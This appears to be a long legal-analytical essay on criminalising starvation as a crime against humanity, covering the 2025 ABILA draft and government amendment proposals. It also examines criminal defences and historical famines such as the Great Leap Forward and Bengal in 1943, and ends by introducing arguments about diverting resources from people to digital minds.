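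In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity, including "knowingly causing prolonged starvation". It concluded that they had acted to preserve the political system, fully aware that their decisions would make the starvation worse. This conduct almost exactly matches the more serious crime Marcus proposed, but the commission relied on the existing charge of "other inhumane acts".

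### What starvation is for

Marcus's proposal assumes that people cause famines, since punishing officials would achieve little if rainfall were the main cause. Human responsibility for famine is also de Waal's main theme. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), he points out that "to starve" can be a transitive verb, something one person does to another. Deaths in great famines fell steeply after about 1980, as fewer governments pursued murderous policies and relief improved, and the recent return of famine has come mostly from wars. De Waal wants mass starvation to become so disgraceful that leaders will not risk being associated with it. He thinks criminal law can contribute to that, though he does not expect courts to end famine by themselves.

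Bridget Conley and de Waal asked what those who starve others hope to gain. In *The Purposes of Starvation* (2019) they list nine aims:

- exterminating a group;
- controlling a population by weakening it;
- gaining territory;
- driving people out of an area;
- punishing them;
- extracting or stealing their property;
- exploiting them to an extreme degree;
- supplying an army;
- transforming a whole society.

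Southern Sudan in the late 1980s is an example of extraction. Militias armed by the government raided Dinka villages and took their cattle. The political economist David Keen documented how merchants and army officers then bought the remaining animals cheaply from hungry families and sold them grain at famine prices. The traders profited from dealing with these families, so they did not need the Dinka to die.

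In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to transform Chinese society by moving peasants into communes and industrialising within a few years. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests, and the state based its share on those reports. In 1959, with people already starving, China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed 20 million people for a year at 200 kg each. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy. Mao dismissed him, and the state went on collecting grain. The famine worked against the leaders' aim of building a modern communist economy because it killed the workers they needed.

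Only the first of the nine purposes requires anyone to die. Governments use hunger as a means to punish people or drive them out, but when they want to take people's cattle or grain or build a new kind of society, hunger is usually a by-product that they may know about and accept. A crime that requires a wish to starve people would therefore cover the punitive cases but miss most of the others, including some of the deadliest famines in history.

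Rhoda Howard-Hassmann, a sociologist who studies human rights, extends the idea beyond famine. *State Food Crimes* (2016) covers governments that cause malnutrition as well as those that cause mass death. Its modern cases are North Korea, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, and the West Bank and Gaza. In Venezuela, the government held food prices below the cost of production and seized farms and food companies, and the shops emptied. Howard-Hassmann argues that free speech and secure property protect people from hunger, and considers whether the world needs a new treaty on the right to food. The wider scope makes sense, because malnutrition can stunt a generation without reaching the famine thresholds. But it also brings the argument much closer to ordinary economic policy, since many governments have controlled food prices, often with the support of people who later faced shortages.

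### Whether existing crimes are enough

Randle DeFalco doubts that the law needs a separate famine crime. In *Conceptualizing Famine as a Subject of International Criminal Justice* (2017), he treats famine as a way of causing harm, like mass shooting, which needs no crime of its own because murder and extermination already cover it. Likewise, an official who starves people may be guilty of extermination, persecution or other inhumane acts, depending on the facts. In his book *Invisible Atrocities* (2022), DeFalco argues that international lawyers neglect slow and undramatic harm because it does not match their idea of an atrocity. On this view, they might neglect a new famine crime for the same reason they neglect the existing crimes that could apply to famine.

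The North Korean findings support DeFalco, since the commission did not need a new crime to reach them. But a commission of inquiry cannot convict anyone, and international prosecutors have brought hardly any famine cases outside war and its aftermath.

The American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), a society of international lawyers, set up a study group on the planned treaty. The group's *Starvation as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025) argues that the existing crimes leave gaps. It points out that murder and extermination do not cover people who survive. Torture requires that the victim be in the accused's custody or control, which excludes people who starve at home because someone has destroyed their farms, and persecution requires discrimination.

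The group concedes that a prosecutor could charge starvation as an "other inhumane act". It thinks a named crime would still help by making clearer to officials what they may not do and by overcoming the hesitation of prosecutors and judges. This is partly a claim about how lawyers behave, and it is hard to test. Forced marriage offers some support, since courts first dealt with it as an "other inhumane act" and several governments now want the treaty to name it.

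The group argued in 2025 that most people in crisis-level hunger live outside armed conflicts, where the war crime of starvation cannot apply. In the figures for 2025, however, slightly more than half of these people, 147 million out of 266 million, were living in armed conflicts. The war crime still does not cover the other 119 million or so, though no one has committed a crime against most of them.

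### The two limbs of the 2025 draft

Crimes against humanity still have no treaty of their own, unlike genocide, which has had one since 1948. In 2019 the International Law Commission finished draft articles on them, with a list of crimes that closely follows the Rome Statute. A group at the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA) wants to add starvation to that list. A subgroup chaired by Tom Dannenbaum wrote the proposed clause, which was published on 17 November 2025. The reasons given for it include his argument that prolonged hunger sets people's bodily needs against their commitments to family and society.

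The ABILA Study Group defines starvation as depriving people of objects indispensable to survival, in particular food, safe water and the systems that produce, maintain or distribute them. The deprivation must also meet one of two tests, known to lawyers as limbs.

Under the first limb, the accused must deprive people "in a way calculated to deny those objects' sustenance value". The group took "calculated" from the definitions of extermination and genocide, and "sustenance value" from the 1977 ban on destroying civilians' food. A governor who poisons a district's wells to make its people thirsty clearly meets this test. The prosecutor need not show that anyone became thin or ill. The group reasons that starvation works slowly and its effects are hard to trace, so someone who sets out to deny people food should not escape liability because doctors cannot measure the result.

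The first limb is less certain to apply where the accused wants the food for something else. An official who requisitions grain for export is using its commercial value, and the villagers' loss is a side effect. Whether the requisition is "calculated" to deny them sustenance depends on whether that word means "aimed" or merely "likely", which was already disputed when the group borrowed it.

The second limb avoids that question by covering deprivation that "would be expected to cause or exacerbate acute malnutrition" among the people affected. The official who exports the grain can therefore be guilty without wanting anyone to go hungry. The second limb, like the first, requires neither a war nor a death.

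The draft does not strictly require malnutrition either, because its test is what "would be expected". The officials who stopped all food to a camp for twelve days did not commit extermination, because everyone survived. They could still be guilty of starvation under the draft, even if the relief agency had arrived early enough to prevent most of the harm.

Health workers can measure acute malnutrition, usually by comparing a child's weight with their height or by putting a tape around the upper arm. The word "exacerbate" matters because many poor districts already have high rates. A district of 100,000 people might have 17,000 children under five, of whom 10%, or 1,700, are acutely malnourished in a normal year. If officials expect a requisition to raise the rate to 14%, they expect another 680 malnourished children. The draft sets no minimum increase, so this increase would be enough to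 meet the definition.

Proof of starvation alone would not be enough for a conviction, because the draft keeps the requirement of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. But adding starvation to the list of crimes against humanity would change how a prosecutor proves the attack. At present, causing hunger counts towards the attack only if it amounts to murder or another listed crime. Under the draft, thousands of acts of starvation could make up the attack. The prosecutor would still have to show a policy directed against civilians, which remains difficult when the government says its aim was to obtain grain.

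Medicine fits the clause badly, although the words "in particular" do not exclude it. Depriving a diabetic of insulin does not cause acute malnutrition, and insulin has no "sustenance value" in the ordinary sense. A prosecutor would do better to charge murder or another inhumane act.

The broader proposals that the ABILA Study Group (2026) issued in March leave the starvation clause unchanged. The group would also add "acts or omissions" to the articles on states' duties and on national criminal law. That would strengthen a case against officials who withhold food they have a duty to supply, although the prosecutor would still have to show that withholding it "deprives" people. The group also proposes a new crime of destroying the environment, including agricultural production, as a means of harming civilians, so an army that salts farmland might commit both this crime and starvation.

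### What governments have tabled

The UN General Assembly invited governments to propose amendments by 30 April 2026. The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists more than 60 submissions. At least three governments (Mexico, Palestine and Uruguay) want starvation listed as a crime. None adopted the study group's wording, and all three drew more directly on Article 54 of Protocol I, the 1977 rule for armies.

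Article 54 requires a "specific purpose" of denying people sustenance, whatever the motive. A general who burns crops violates it only if he is trying to deprive someone of food, whether to starve people, to make them leave or for any other reason.

The joint clause from Mexico and the State of Palestine keeps the words "whatever the motive" but drops the requirement of a specific purpose. It covers "depriving, destroying, removing, denying access to, or rendering useless" objects indispensable to a civilian population, and expressly includes impeding relief. It lists medicine and shelter along with food, crops, livestock and irrigation works. It does not require malnutrition or death. The State of Palestine repeats the clause in its own submission and also proposes adding safe water and shelter to the examples under extermination.

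This is the broadest of the texts, and probably too broad. It lists shelter and does not require hunger, so a government that systematically demolished a minority's homes could be guilty of starvation even if everyone had enough to eat. The demolitions may well be a crime against humanity, but it would be strange to call them starvation.

Uruguay's *Draft amendments to the articles of the International Law Commission* contains a narrower clause. It requires "the specific purpose of denying" food, water or medicine to civilians, and covers only attacking, destroying, removing or disabling those objects. Like Article 54, it therefore doesn't cover an official who turns back an aid convoy. But it would cover a government that denies food to villages to make them hand over hidden grain, because the denial is deliberate and the clause applies regardless of motive.

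The table applies these texts to an official who requisitions a district's grain, assuming that the prosecutor has already proved an attack on civilians.

| Why the official takes the grain | Study group: "calculated to deny" | Study group: "would be expected" | Joint clause of Mexico and Palestine | Uruguay's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So that the inhabitants will go hungry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
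| For export, knowing that children will become malnourished | Only if "calculated" means "likely" | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| For export, accepting a serious risk of this | Probably not | Depends on the country's general rule on intent | Probably, if the official knows that people live on this grain | Probably not |
| For export, without ever looking at the stock figures | No | Only if the test is what a careful official would expect | Probably not | No |

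*Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026), a survey of the submissions, gives a slightly different count. It leaves out Uruguay's clause and treats Mexico's separate submission as a second starvation proposal because that submission's definition of extermination refers to food and medicine. But that wording is already in the Commission's 2019 draft, and Mexico left it unchanged.

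### Who objects

The resistance is to adding crimes in general, and no government appears to have objected specifically to the starvation clauses. Israel's *Draft articles on Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) calls efforts to include "novel crimes" counter-productive because fewer states would join the treaty. Israel would consider adding a crime that already exists in customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

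The study group responds by citing Israel's own 1950 law for punishing Nazis, which listed starvation as a crime against humanity. Starvation formed part of the basis for Adolf Eichmann's conviction in 1961, when the judges made findings about the tiny rations in the Warsaw and Vilna ghettos. Israel's Supreme Court held the next year that the crimes in that law had always been international crimes.

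One country's statute does not create customary law, but this history makes it difficult for Israel to call the crime new. The history supports the first limb much better than the second, because the Nazis rationed the ghettos to destroy the people inside, so nobody had to decide whether an official who merely foresaw malnutrition would be guilty.

Other governments want to stay close to the Rome Statute's definition of crimes against humanity. Switzerland's *Proposals for Amendments to the Draft Articles* stresses compatibility with that definition and proposes no new crimes, although Switzerland led the campaign to extend the war crime of starvation to civil wars. The Netherlands also preferred the Rome Statute definition, for consistency and legal certainty, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 40th meeting* (2024). If the draft articles listed starvation and the Rome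 Statute did not, a national court could convict someone of starvation as a crime against humanity while the ICC could not.

Supporters of the change can answer that the Rome Statute definition was a compromise. Sadat (2026), the study group's chair, notes in *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group* that the International Law Commission never considered additional crimes on their merits. Not all governments that value the existing definition want to keep it unchanged. In *Statement by Loureen Sayej* (Sayej, 2026), Palestine's delegate saw value in the Rome Statute's text but told the January meeting that "we are not saying do not touch the current definition".

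Raman reports that China and Brazil want to narrow the provision on other inhumane acts. Israel also has doubts about it. That provision is currently the main protection for people who survive starvation. If governments narrowed it and also rejected a starvation clause, the treaty would cover less starvation than the Rome Statute does.

### From April 2027 to a treaty

Governments debated the draft articles at the UN in 2023 and 2024, then met in New York in January 2026 for the first preparatory session. They had agreed in advance that the chair would not summarise the arguments, so *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group* (Smyth, 2026) records only which articles they discussed and when. The United Nations has scheduled the second preparatory session for 12 to 15 April 2027, when delegates will receive a single text that combines the 2019 draft with the proposed amendments. The treaty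 conference will meet for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

The four days in April 2027 matter partly because delegates will also discuss the conference's rules of procedure. Israel wants a consensus-based process, which would let a few governments keep starvation off the list. Majority voting would make its inclusion more likely. In 1998 governments adopted the Rome Statute by 120 votes to 7, with the United States, China and Israel among those opposed.

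Raman expects most of the proposed crimes to survive into the combined text, and forced marriage to reach the final treaty. Five submissions asked for forced marriage, and Britain devoted its entire submission to it. The proposed crime of starvation does not yet have a comparable sponsor. Its supporters also disagree about the wording, which Mexico and Uruguay interpret differently, so the clause will be easy to bargain away.

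Even a strong clause would have limited effect, because the treaty would not create a court or change the Rome Statute. States that join would have to make the listed crimes offences in their own law, and either prosecute suspects found on their territory or send them to another state or an international court that will. At present, if a former food minister who starved a province in peacetime retires abroad, the host country may have no law under which to charge the minister with starvation.

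Raman argues that governments readily add crimes because each one extends the powers of their own prosecutors, whereas a monitoring body would let outsiders question their conduct. Only Portugal and the Nordic countries drafted provisions for such a body. Relying on national prosecutors without outside monitoring is a serious weakness in starvation cases, because the authorities best placed to collect evidence usually work for the government that caused the hunger and are unlikely to prosecute its ministers while it remains in power.

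### Bad policy, vague words and selective enforcement

Governments can make terrible decisions about food without committing a crime. In the spring of 2021, Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, banned imports of chemical fertiliser, partly to save foreign currency and partly to make farming organic. Harvests fell, as agronomists had warned, and the government dropped the ban within about seven months. If ministers risked prison for such mistakes, they might avoid necessary reforms or hide forecasts that prosecutors could later use against them.

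Marcus's scale meets much of this objection, because Sri Lanka's government reversed its fertiliser ban once the damage was clear and so did not recklessly persist in causing a famine. The study group's second limb excludes the case less clearly. Fertiliser is part of the system that produces food, and a prosecutor could argue that the warnings made malnutrition an expected result. The president's defence would then depend almost entirely on the requirement of an attack on civilians. That defence would probably succeed, since the ban was not directed against anyone, but a definition that relies so heavily on another element to exclude foolish farm policy is too wide.

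Economic sanctions are a harder case, because they deliberately pressure a country and officials often know that ordinary people will suffer. During the UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, many critics accused the Security Council of starving children, though later research found that Iraq's government had manipulated the best-known survey of child deaths. Sanctions usually exempt food, but they can still stop a country from paying for it or repairing its water plants. A court might decide that such measures target a government and not its civilians, but states that rely on sanctions still have an obvious reason to oppose the second limb.

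The words "would be expected" are also unclear. They could refer to what the accused expected or to what a careful official would have expected. The ABILA Study Group refers to the ordinary rules on foreseeable consequences, but these differ between legal systems. The Rome Statute requires something close to certainty, while German law generally treats the conscious acceptance of a risk as intent. The draft treaty has no general rule of its own, so an official's guilt could depend on which country tries the case.

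It is also unclear how likely the malnutrition has to be. Suppose a ministry's analysts see a 40% chance that a policy will leave 5,000 more children acutely malnourished and a 60% chance that it will harm none. The expected number in the statistical sense is 2,000 children, but in ordinary speech the policy would not be expected to cause malnutrition, because it probably won't. Criminal law should specify which meaning applies rather than leave the choice to each judge.

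Supporters can reply that "other inhumane acts" is even vaguer, and that malnutrition at least has a clinical definition. That is a good argument for a starvation clause, but not for this wording. A better second limb would require the accused to know that acute malnutrition would follow in the ordinary course of events. It would still cover an official who has seen the forecasts and exports the grain anyway. It would not cover Marcus's lesser crime, since an official who ignored the evidence might never have known. However, courts in many countries treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge.

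Of the objections to the proposed crime, selective enforcement is the hardest to address through better drafting. All the suspects in the ICC's early trials were African, and national courts that try foreigners for atrocities have mostly dealt with people from weak or defeated governments. A minister from a poor country who mishandled a drought could face arrest on a trip abroad, while officials of a major power whose blockade caused more hunger travelled freely. Murder and torture are also prosecuted selectively, and few people think this is a reason to legalise them. But a starvation charge may be easier to abuse, because a prosecutor can find a food policy that harmed somebody in almost any country.

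The duty to prosecute or extradite would, at least on paper, give governments less freedom to choose which suspects to pursue, but presidents and foreign ministers would still have immunity from foreign courts while in office. Switzerland wants an article, modelled on the Genocide Convention, to ensure that official position cannot block a prosecution, while Israel wants the treaty to state that immunities remain. How this dispute is resolved may affect the outcome of more starvation cases than how the crime is defined, because most people with the power to starve a province hold public office.

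## Whether a good purpose excuses deprivation

Leaders accused of starving people often answer, many of them sincerely, that they were pursuing a worthwhile goal, such as industry, national defence or a better life for the next generation. Criminal courts seldom accept a good purpose as an excuse, because judges ask what the accused intended and knew, and treat the reason for acting as a separate matter. The purpose can still help the defence as evidence of what the accused wanted or expected to happen.

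### Motive and intent

A man who poisons his uncle for the inheritance and one who does it to end the uncle's pain have different motives, but both intend to kill. Both are guilty of murder in most countries, though the second may get a shorter sentence.

International judges take the same view. *Motive*, a digest from the IRMCT, which took over the work of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, includes the appeal of Gaspard Kanyarukiga, a Rwandan businessman. In 2012 the judges declined to consider whether he had lacked a motive, because motive is not an element of any crime. In other cases, judges held that a person can commit genocide for money or political advantage and still intend to destroy the group. Motive may count for or against the accused at sentencing. The IRMCT's *Subjective Elements* also includes a ruling that a perpetrator whose motive is entirely sexual can still intend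 torture, since severe suffering is a likely result of the conduct.

The same reasoning applies to hunger. Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, ran a Khmer Rouge prison and deliberately underfed the inmates to control them and prevent riots. Preventing riots is an ordinary aim for a prison governor, but the Cambodian tribunal still convicted him of the crime of other inhumane acts, as Luciano notes.

In February 2024 Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, said aid would not reach areas held by the Rapid Support Forces until the army had defeated them. Just Security's *Does the ICC Have Jurisdiction Over the Starvation War Crime in Sudan?* treats a wish to put pressure on enemy fighters as a motive that does not make denying civilians food any less intentional.

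### "Whatever the motive"

Article 54(2) of Protocol I applies only when the specific purpose is to deny people sustenance, "whatever the motive". A general who burns a province's rice to make the inhabitants leave breaks the rule even if he believes leaving will save their lives. If he burns the rice to clear a line of fire, he lacks the specific purpose, and the phrase "whatever the motive" does not remove that requirement.

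Governments disagree about how much this leaves out. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the paragraph does not apply to attacks carried out for any purpose other than denying sustenance. Akande and Gillard (2019), in *Conflict-induced food insecurity and the war crime of starvation of civilians*, point out that the limit on attacking fields or waterworks that the enemy uses for cover goes further, because it prohibits attacks that would foreseeably cause starvation even if the army's purpose is purely military.

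By contrast, Akande and Gillard think that a commander who turns back aid convoys breaks the general ban on starvation only if the purpose is to starve civilians. They admit that it is unclear why the law should treat the two cases differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to extend the stricter approach. In *IHL and the challenge of maintaining food security in armed conflict*, Pollard (2024) reports the ICRC's view that no one should take action against indispensable objects, "whatever its purpose", if it may be expected to starve civilians or drive them out. That would be a sensible rule, but Pollard acknowledges that some states still insist on a specific purpose. The rule would also cover only action against the objects themselves, and Pollard accepts that hunger caused by a general breakdown of transport in wartime would not necessarily fall under the ban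 on starvation.

Article 54 binds the parties to an armed conflict, so a prosecutor cannot use it against a ministry in a country at peace. The prosecutor has little need for it to reject a good motive as an excuse, because motive does not excuse any crime. But peacetime law does not specifically ban destroying or removing people's food. The clause Mexico and Palestine have proposed for the treaty on crimes against humanity would do so.

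### Where the purpose still matters

A sincere plan to develop the economy is evidence that the planner did not want people to die, especially if the plan depended on their labour. Such evidence matters most for genocide, which requires an aim to destroy a group, and for extermination if judges decide that "calculated" means "aimed". The plan is weaker evidence if the planner used hunger as a tool. Soviet officials who blacklisted villages wanted grain, but they also wanted the villagers to go hungry until they handed it over.

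The purpose can also be relevant to what the planner knew. Someone who expects a new farming system to double the harvest does not expect a famine, even if the forecast is foolish. Article 32 of the Rome Statute allows a mistake of fact as a defence if the accused therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. But a planner who knows that people will starve, and believes that the benefits make this lawful, has made a mistake of law, which is no defence if the mistake is only about whether the conduct is a crime.

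A failed policy can therefore often be distinguished from a crime only after the government learns that people are starving. A government that meant to feed them has every reason to stop at that point. If it carries on, its original hopes are much weaker evidence of its state of mind. Luciano thinks that the Soviet leaders of 1946–47 did not mean to cause mass death but knew that it would almost certainly follow, and concludes that this satisfies Article 30. The prosecutor would still have to prove a policy of attacking civilians, which a development aim makes harder.

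### Defence of other people

A planner who admits knowing that people would starve might still claim that starving them protected others. Suppose a minister sells a province's grain reserve abroad to pay for a fertiliser plant, sincerely intending to prevent hunger. The ministry's economists correctly forecast that 10,000 people will starve this year and that the plant will save 50,000 people from hunger over the next twenty years.

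Article 31 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, lists the main defences. One covers a person who acts reasonably, and in proportion to the danger, to defend themselves or someone else against an imminent and unlawful use of force. In war crimes cases, it also covers defending property essential for survival. Ambos, in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility*, explains that force is "imminent" if it is about to happen, happening or continuing, so a pre-emptive strike does not qualify. The threat must also be real, though an honest mistake about it may count as a mistake of fact.

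The minister does not meet the first requirement of this defence, because poverty will kill the 50,000 and poverty is not a use of force. The defence exists to let people repel an attacker, and the people who lose their grain are not attacking anyone. If armed villagers ambushed a grain convoy, the guards could use proportionate force to protect the drivers, but nobody could lawfully starve the village in return.

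### Duress and necessity

The other possible defence, in Article 31(1)(d), combines duress and necessity, which national laws often separate. Duress means that a threat leaves a person with no real choice, as when a soldier must shoot a prisoner or be shot, while necessity means choosing the lesser of two evils. Under the Article, the threat can come from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control, so a natural disaster could qualify.

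| Condition | Does the minister meet it? |
|---|---|
| A threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or someone else | Not for hunger spread over the next twenty years |
| Other people made the threat, or it arose from circumstances beyond the accused's control | Perhaps, since the minister did not create the country's poverty |
| The accused acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid it | No, if a loan, foreign aid or a smaller plant would have done |
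| The accused did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one avoided | Arguably yes, since 10,000 deaths are fewer than 50,000 |

The ICC has applied the first condition strictly. Dominic Ongwen, whom the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted as a child, became one of its commanders and pleaded duress at his trial. The judges found that he had not been under the required threat, and the Appeals Chamber agreed in 2022. *The Defence of Duress* (Lubaale, 2025) reports their view that the threatened harm must come "sufficiently soon" and that judges must assess the threat objectively. In the 2024 case of Al Hassan, an Islamic police chief in Timbuktu, Judge Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua criticised the narrow interpretation in Ongwen and took a more generous view. Lubaale also doubts that harm should have to be immediate. Deaths that might occur in the 2040s are far from imminent even on a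 looser test.

The minister's best argument concerns the last condition, which judges assess subjectively and which does not require the accused to have actually avoided the greater harm. Courts have usually refused to weigh numbers of lives against each other, although the wording seems to allow it. After the Second World War, German doctors who had taken part in the Nazi killing of patients argued that they had sacrificed a few to save many others. According to Ambos, the German Supreme Court for the British Zone replied that they had a duty to help all their patients equally. Paul Touvier, a French militia officer, claimed that he had reduced the number of Jews to be killed from thirty to seven. France's highest court held that all lives have equal value, so no life can prevail over another.

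In an older English case, starving sailors shipwrecked from the *Mignonette* killed and ate the cabin boy in 1884, and the judges held that necessity did not excuse murder. The Crown then commuted the death sentences to six months in prison. Ambos takes such leniency as a sign that the law should not exclude duress completely, even when the accused has killed innocent people, because it should not demand heroism. That is a good argument for excusing a village official who is forced at gunpoint to collect the last sacks of grain, but not for excusing the minister, who was under no personal pressure. Ambos notes that decision-makers cannot plead duress, because coercion runs from the top down, and neither can people who caused the danger themselves.

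The minister could also invoke Article 31(3), which lets the court consider defences drawn from other applicable law, including principles common to national legal systems. Several countries recognise a general defence of choosing the lesser evil, but the rulings against the doctors and Touvier make it unlikely that judges would extend it to killing some people for the benefit of others.

### Sharing out a shortage and creating one

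Officials sometimes have to decide who eats because there is not enough food for everyone. Suppose snow closes the only road to a mountain district of 100,000 people for 150 days. The district has 3,000 tonnes of food, and no aircraft can land. Equal shares would be 200 grams a day, and doctors expect nearly everyone on that ration to die before spring. Most people given 400 grams a day would live, but there is only enough for 50,000.

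A council that uses a lottery to choose 50,000 people to feed will let many of the others die, but it has a much stronger case than the minister. Death is close, the council did not cause the snow, and an equal division would kill more people. The European rulings against weighing lives should not apply, because the doctors and Touvier took part in state killing programmes, while this council is dividing food that cannot save everyone. A prosecutor would struggle to show an attack on civilians, or even that the council had deprived anyone of food, before any defence was considered.

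Now suppose the district had 7,500 tonnes in November, enough for 500 grams each, and the council sold 4,500 tonnes to finance a ski resort, knowing the road would close. By December it faces the same choice. Its lottery may still be the best way to divide what remains, but the council cannot excuse the sale by citing an emergency it created.

How officials choose whom to feed first also matters. Putting small children first, or the engineers clearing the road, has some connection with keeping people alive, but putting members of the ruling party first does not and could be persecution of everyone else. Most famines are more complicated than either version of the district, because drought or war causes part of the shortage and government decisions make it worse. A court would then have to ask how much each official's decision added to the shortage and what that official knew at the time.

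### The Great Leap Forward

China's leaders needed grain to feed the growing cities and pay for foreign machinery. These are official figures as Chinese statisticians later corrected them. All are in millions of tonnes except those in the last column.

| Year | Harvest | Collected by the state | Kept after selling some back to villages | Exported | Left per villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 48 | 34 | 2.1 | 294 kg |
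| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 42 | 2.9 | 286 kg |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 48 | 4.2 | 223 kg |
| 1960 | 144 | 51 | 31 | 2.7 | 212 kg |

The last column includes seed and animal feed, so people had less than this to eat. The amount left per villager fell by 71 kg between 1957 and 1959. The smaller harvest accounts for about 46 kg of this, and the state's larger share for the other 25 kg. Bad weather, the communes, and the transfer of farm workers to steel furnaces and building sites all reduced the harvest, but historians disagree about how much each contributed.

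At the time, officials reported a 1959 harvest of 270 million tonnes, 100 million more than the later figure. If that had been true, the 67 million tonnes collected would have been 25% of the harvest, the same share as in 1957, rather than 40%. A leader who believed the report could have thought that each villager still had about 400 kg. This possible mistake of fact is the best argument for the defence, although the leaders had strong reasons to distrust the reports.

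In April 1959 Mao Zedong received an official report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food, and he had it sent urgently to provincial leaders. After he dismissed Peng Dehuai that summer, the party began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts, and few people then dared to report a poor harvest. During 1960 news of mass deaths reached Beijing from several provinces. In late October Mao read a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about one million of its eight million people died. In November the leadership ordered emergency changes to the communes, and in 1961 it collected less grain and imported nearly six million tonnes.

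Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to at least 45 million, the figure given by the historian Frank Dikötter. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimates 36 million, and several demographers estimate about 30 million. The estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how many deaths went unregistered and how many people would have died in normal years.

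Historians also dispute what Mao was prepared to accept. At a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, he said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Dikötter treats this as evidence of Mao's attitude to the famine. Anthony Garnaut, who examined the minutes, argues that Mao was speaking figuratively about cancelling half of the country's industrial projects. Garnaut's reading better fits the discussion at the meeting, and a prosecutor would be unwise to build a case on the remark.

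The evidence does not show that Mao wanted peasants to die. For 1958 and early 1959 it supports recklessness at most. The record grain collection of late 1959 is harder to classify, because Mao knew of hunger but may have believed the new harvest figures, partly because he had silenced the people who could have corrected them. The case for oblique intent is strongest for the months of 1960 when leaders had news of mass deaths and continued to collect and export grain. It is stronger for the suffering than for the deaths, since nobody who read the reports could doubt that people were going hungry. Some local officials in Xinyang can hardly have been mistaken about the harvest, since they beat villagers to make them give up grain, guarded the roads and intercepted letters asking for help.

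A defence of necessity would not help the leaders, because other countries were willing to sell grain, as they did in 1961, and the state had created much of the shortage itself.

### Bengal in 1943

The authorities in Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people, could more plausibly claim to be rationing a real shortage. Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 cut off rice imports, a cyclone struck the coast that October, and disease damaged the main rice crop. Estimates of deaths range from the official inquiry's 1.5 million to about 3.8 million. Most of the victims were rural labourers, fishermen and craftsmen.

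In 1942 the authorities removed rice stocks and took or destroyed tens of thousands of boats along the coast so that an invading Japanese army could not use them. Article 54 did not exist then, but Case Matrix Network describes its exception for scorched-earth tactics on a state's own territory. That exception might have covered removing boats before an expected landing, but it would not have covered what happened to the food supply after the danger of invasion receded.

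The government also gave priority to workers it considered essential to the war effort, including factory workers, railwaymen, dockers and civil servants, most of them in and around Calcutta. It bought rice for them from the countryside, and large employers bought more. The official inquiry estimated the year's shortage at about three weeks' supply, or 6%. If people normally ate 500 grams a day, an equal division would have left them 470 grams. If six million people had still received the full 500 grams, everyone else would have had 467. On these figures, priority supply alone could not have starved anyone. According to Sen, wartime spending, panic buying and hoarding priced labourers out of the market, and government purchases added to the pressure on prices.

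Mark Tauger, a historian who studied rice yields at research stations, thinks the crop failure was much worse than Sen believed. If the shortage was a quarter of the normal supply, equal shares would have been 375 grams each, and giving six million people priority would have cut everyone else's share to 361 grams. The larger the shortage was, the more the policy looks like emergency rationing. But outside Calcutta, officials left most of the rationing to the market, where the poorest people got nothing.

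The British war cabinet could have reduced the shortage. In August 1943 Leopold Amery, the minister responsible for India, asked for 500,000 tons of grain, enough to feed about 5.5 million people for six months at half a kilo each a day. His colleagues offered at most 150,000 tons and did not commit all of it to India. Madhusree Mukerjee argues that ships were available and that Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians, which Amery recorded in his diary, influenced the decision. Churchill's defenders point to the war's demands on shipping, to the larger shipments that followed, and to his unsuccessful request for American ships in April 1944. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda blames the priority given to the war more than he blames speculators or personal malice.

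The record supports a finding that officials in Bengal and Delhi, who misjudged the market and reacted late, were negligent or reckless before the summer of 1943. From August, when a Calcutta newspaper published photographs of the dying, ministers in London knew that people were starving. Their refusal to send more grain comes closer to oblique intent, but a prosecutor would have to prove they were virtually certain that refusing would cause deaths the available ships could have prevented. Churchill's remarks suggest indifference to those deaths rather than a desire for them.

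The prosecutor would also have to show a duty to send food, because the cabinet's main fault was an omission. Britain governed India, and the colonial Famine Codes instructed officials to provide relief once they had declared a famine. Bengal's government never declared one. Its acting governor, Thomas Rutherford, explained that it lacked the food for the rations the code prescribed. His explanation supports a defence of necessity for provincial officials, who could not order ships, but not for the ministers in London who could.

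## Slow diversion of resources from people to AI systems

Leaders have usually justified hunger by saying it benefits other people, but a future government might say it benefits AI systems. Lawyers would then have to reason from treaty texts and from cases about wars and ordinary famines.

### The welfare argument

The argument for favouring AI systems starts from the possibility of digital minds, which are AI systems with conscious experiences and interests of their own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than the people making it lose. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is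 the one that produces the most total welfare.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Software is quick to copy and needs no housing or farmland. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience many years in one calendar year. Its designers could also leave out boredom and much of the pain that humans evolved to feel. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, which is a strong reason to prefer the digital minds if every month counts equally.

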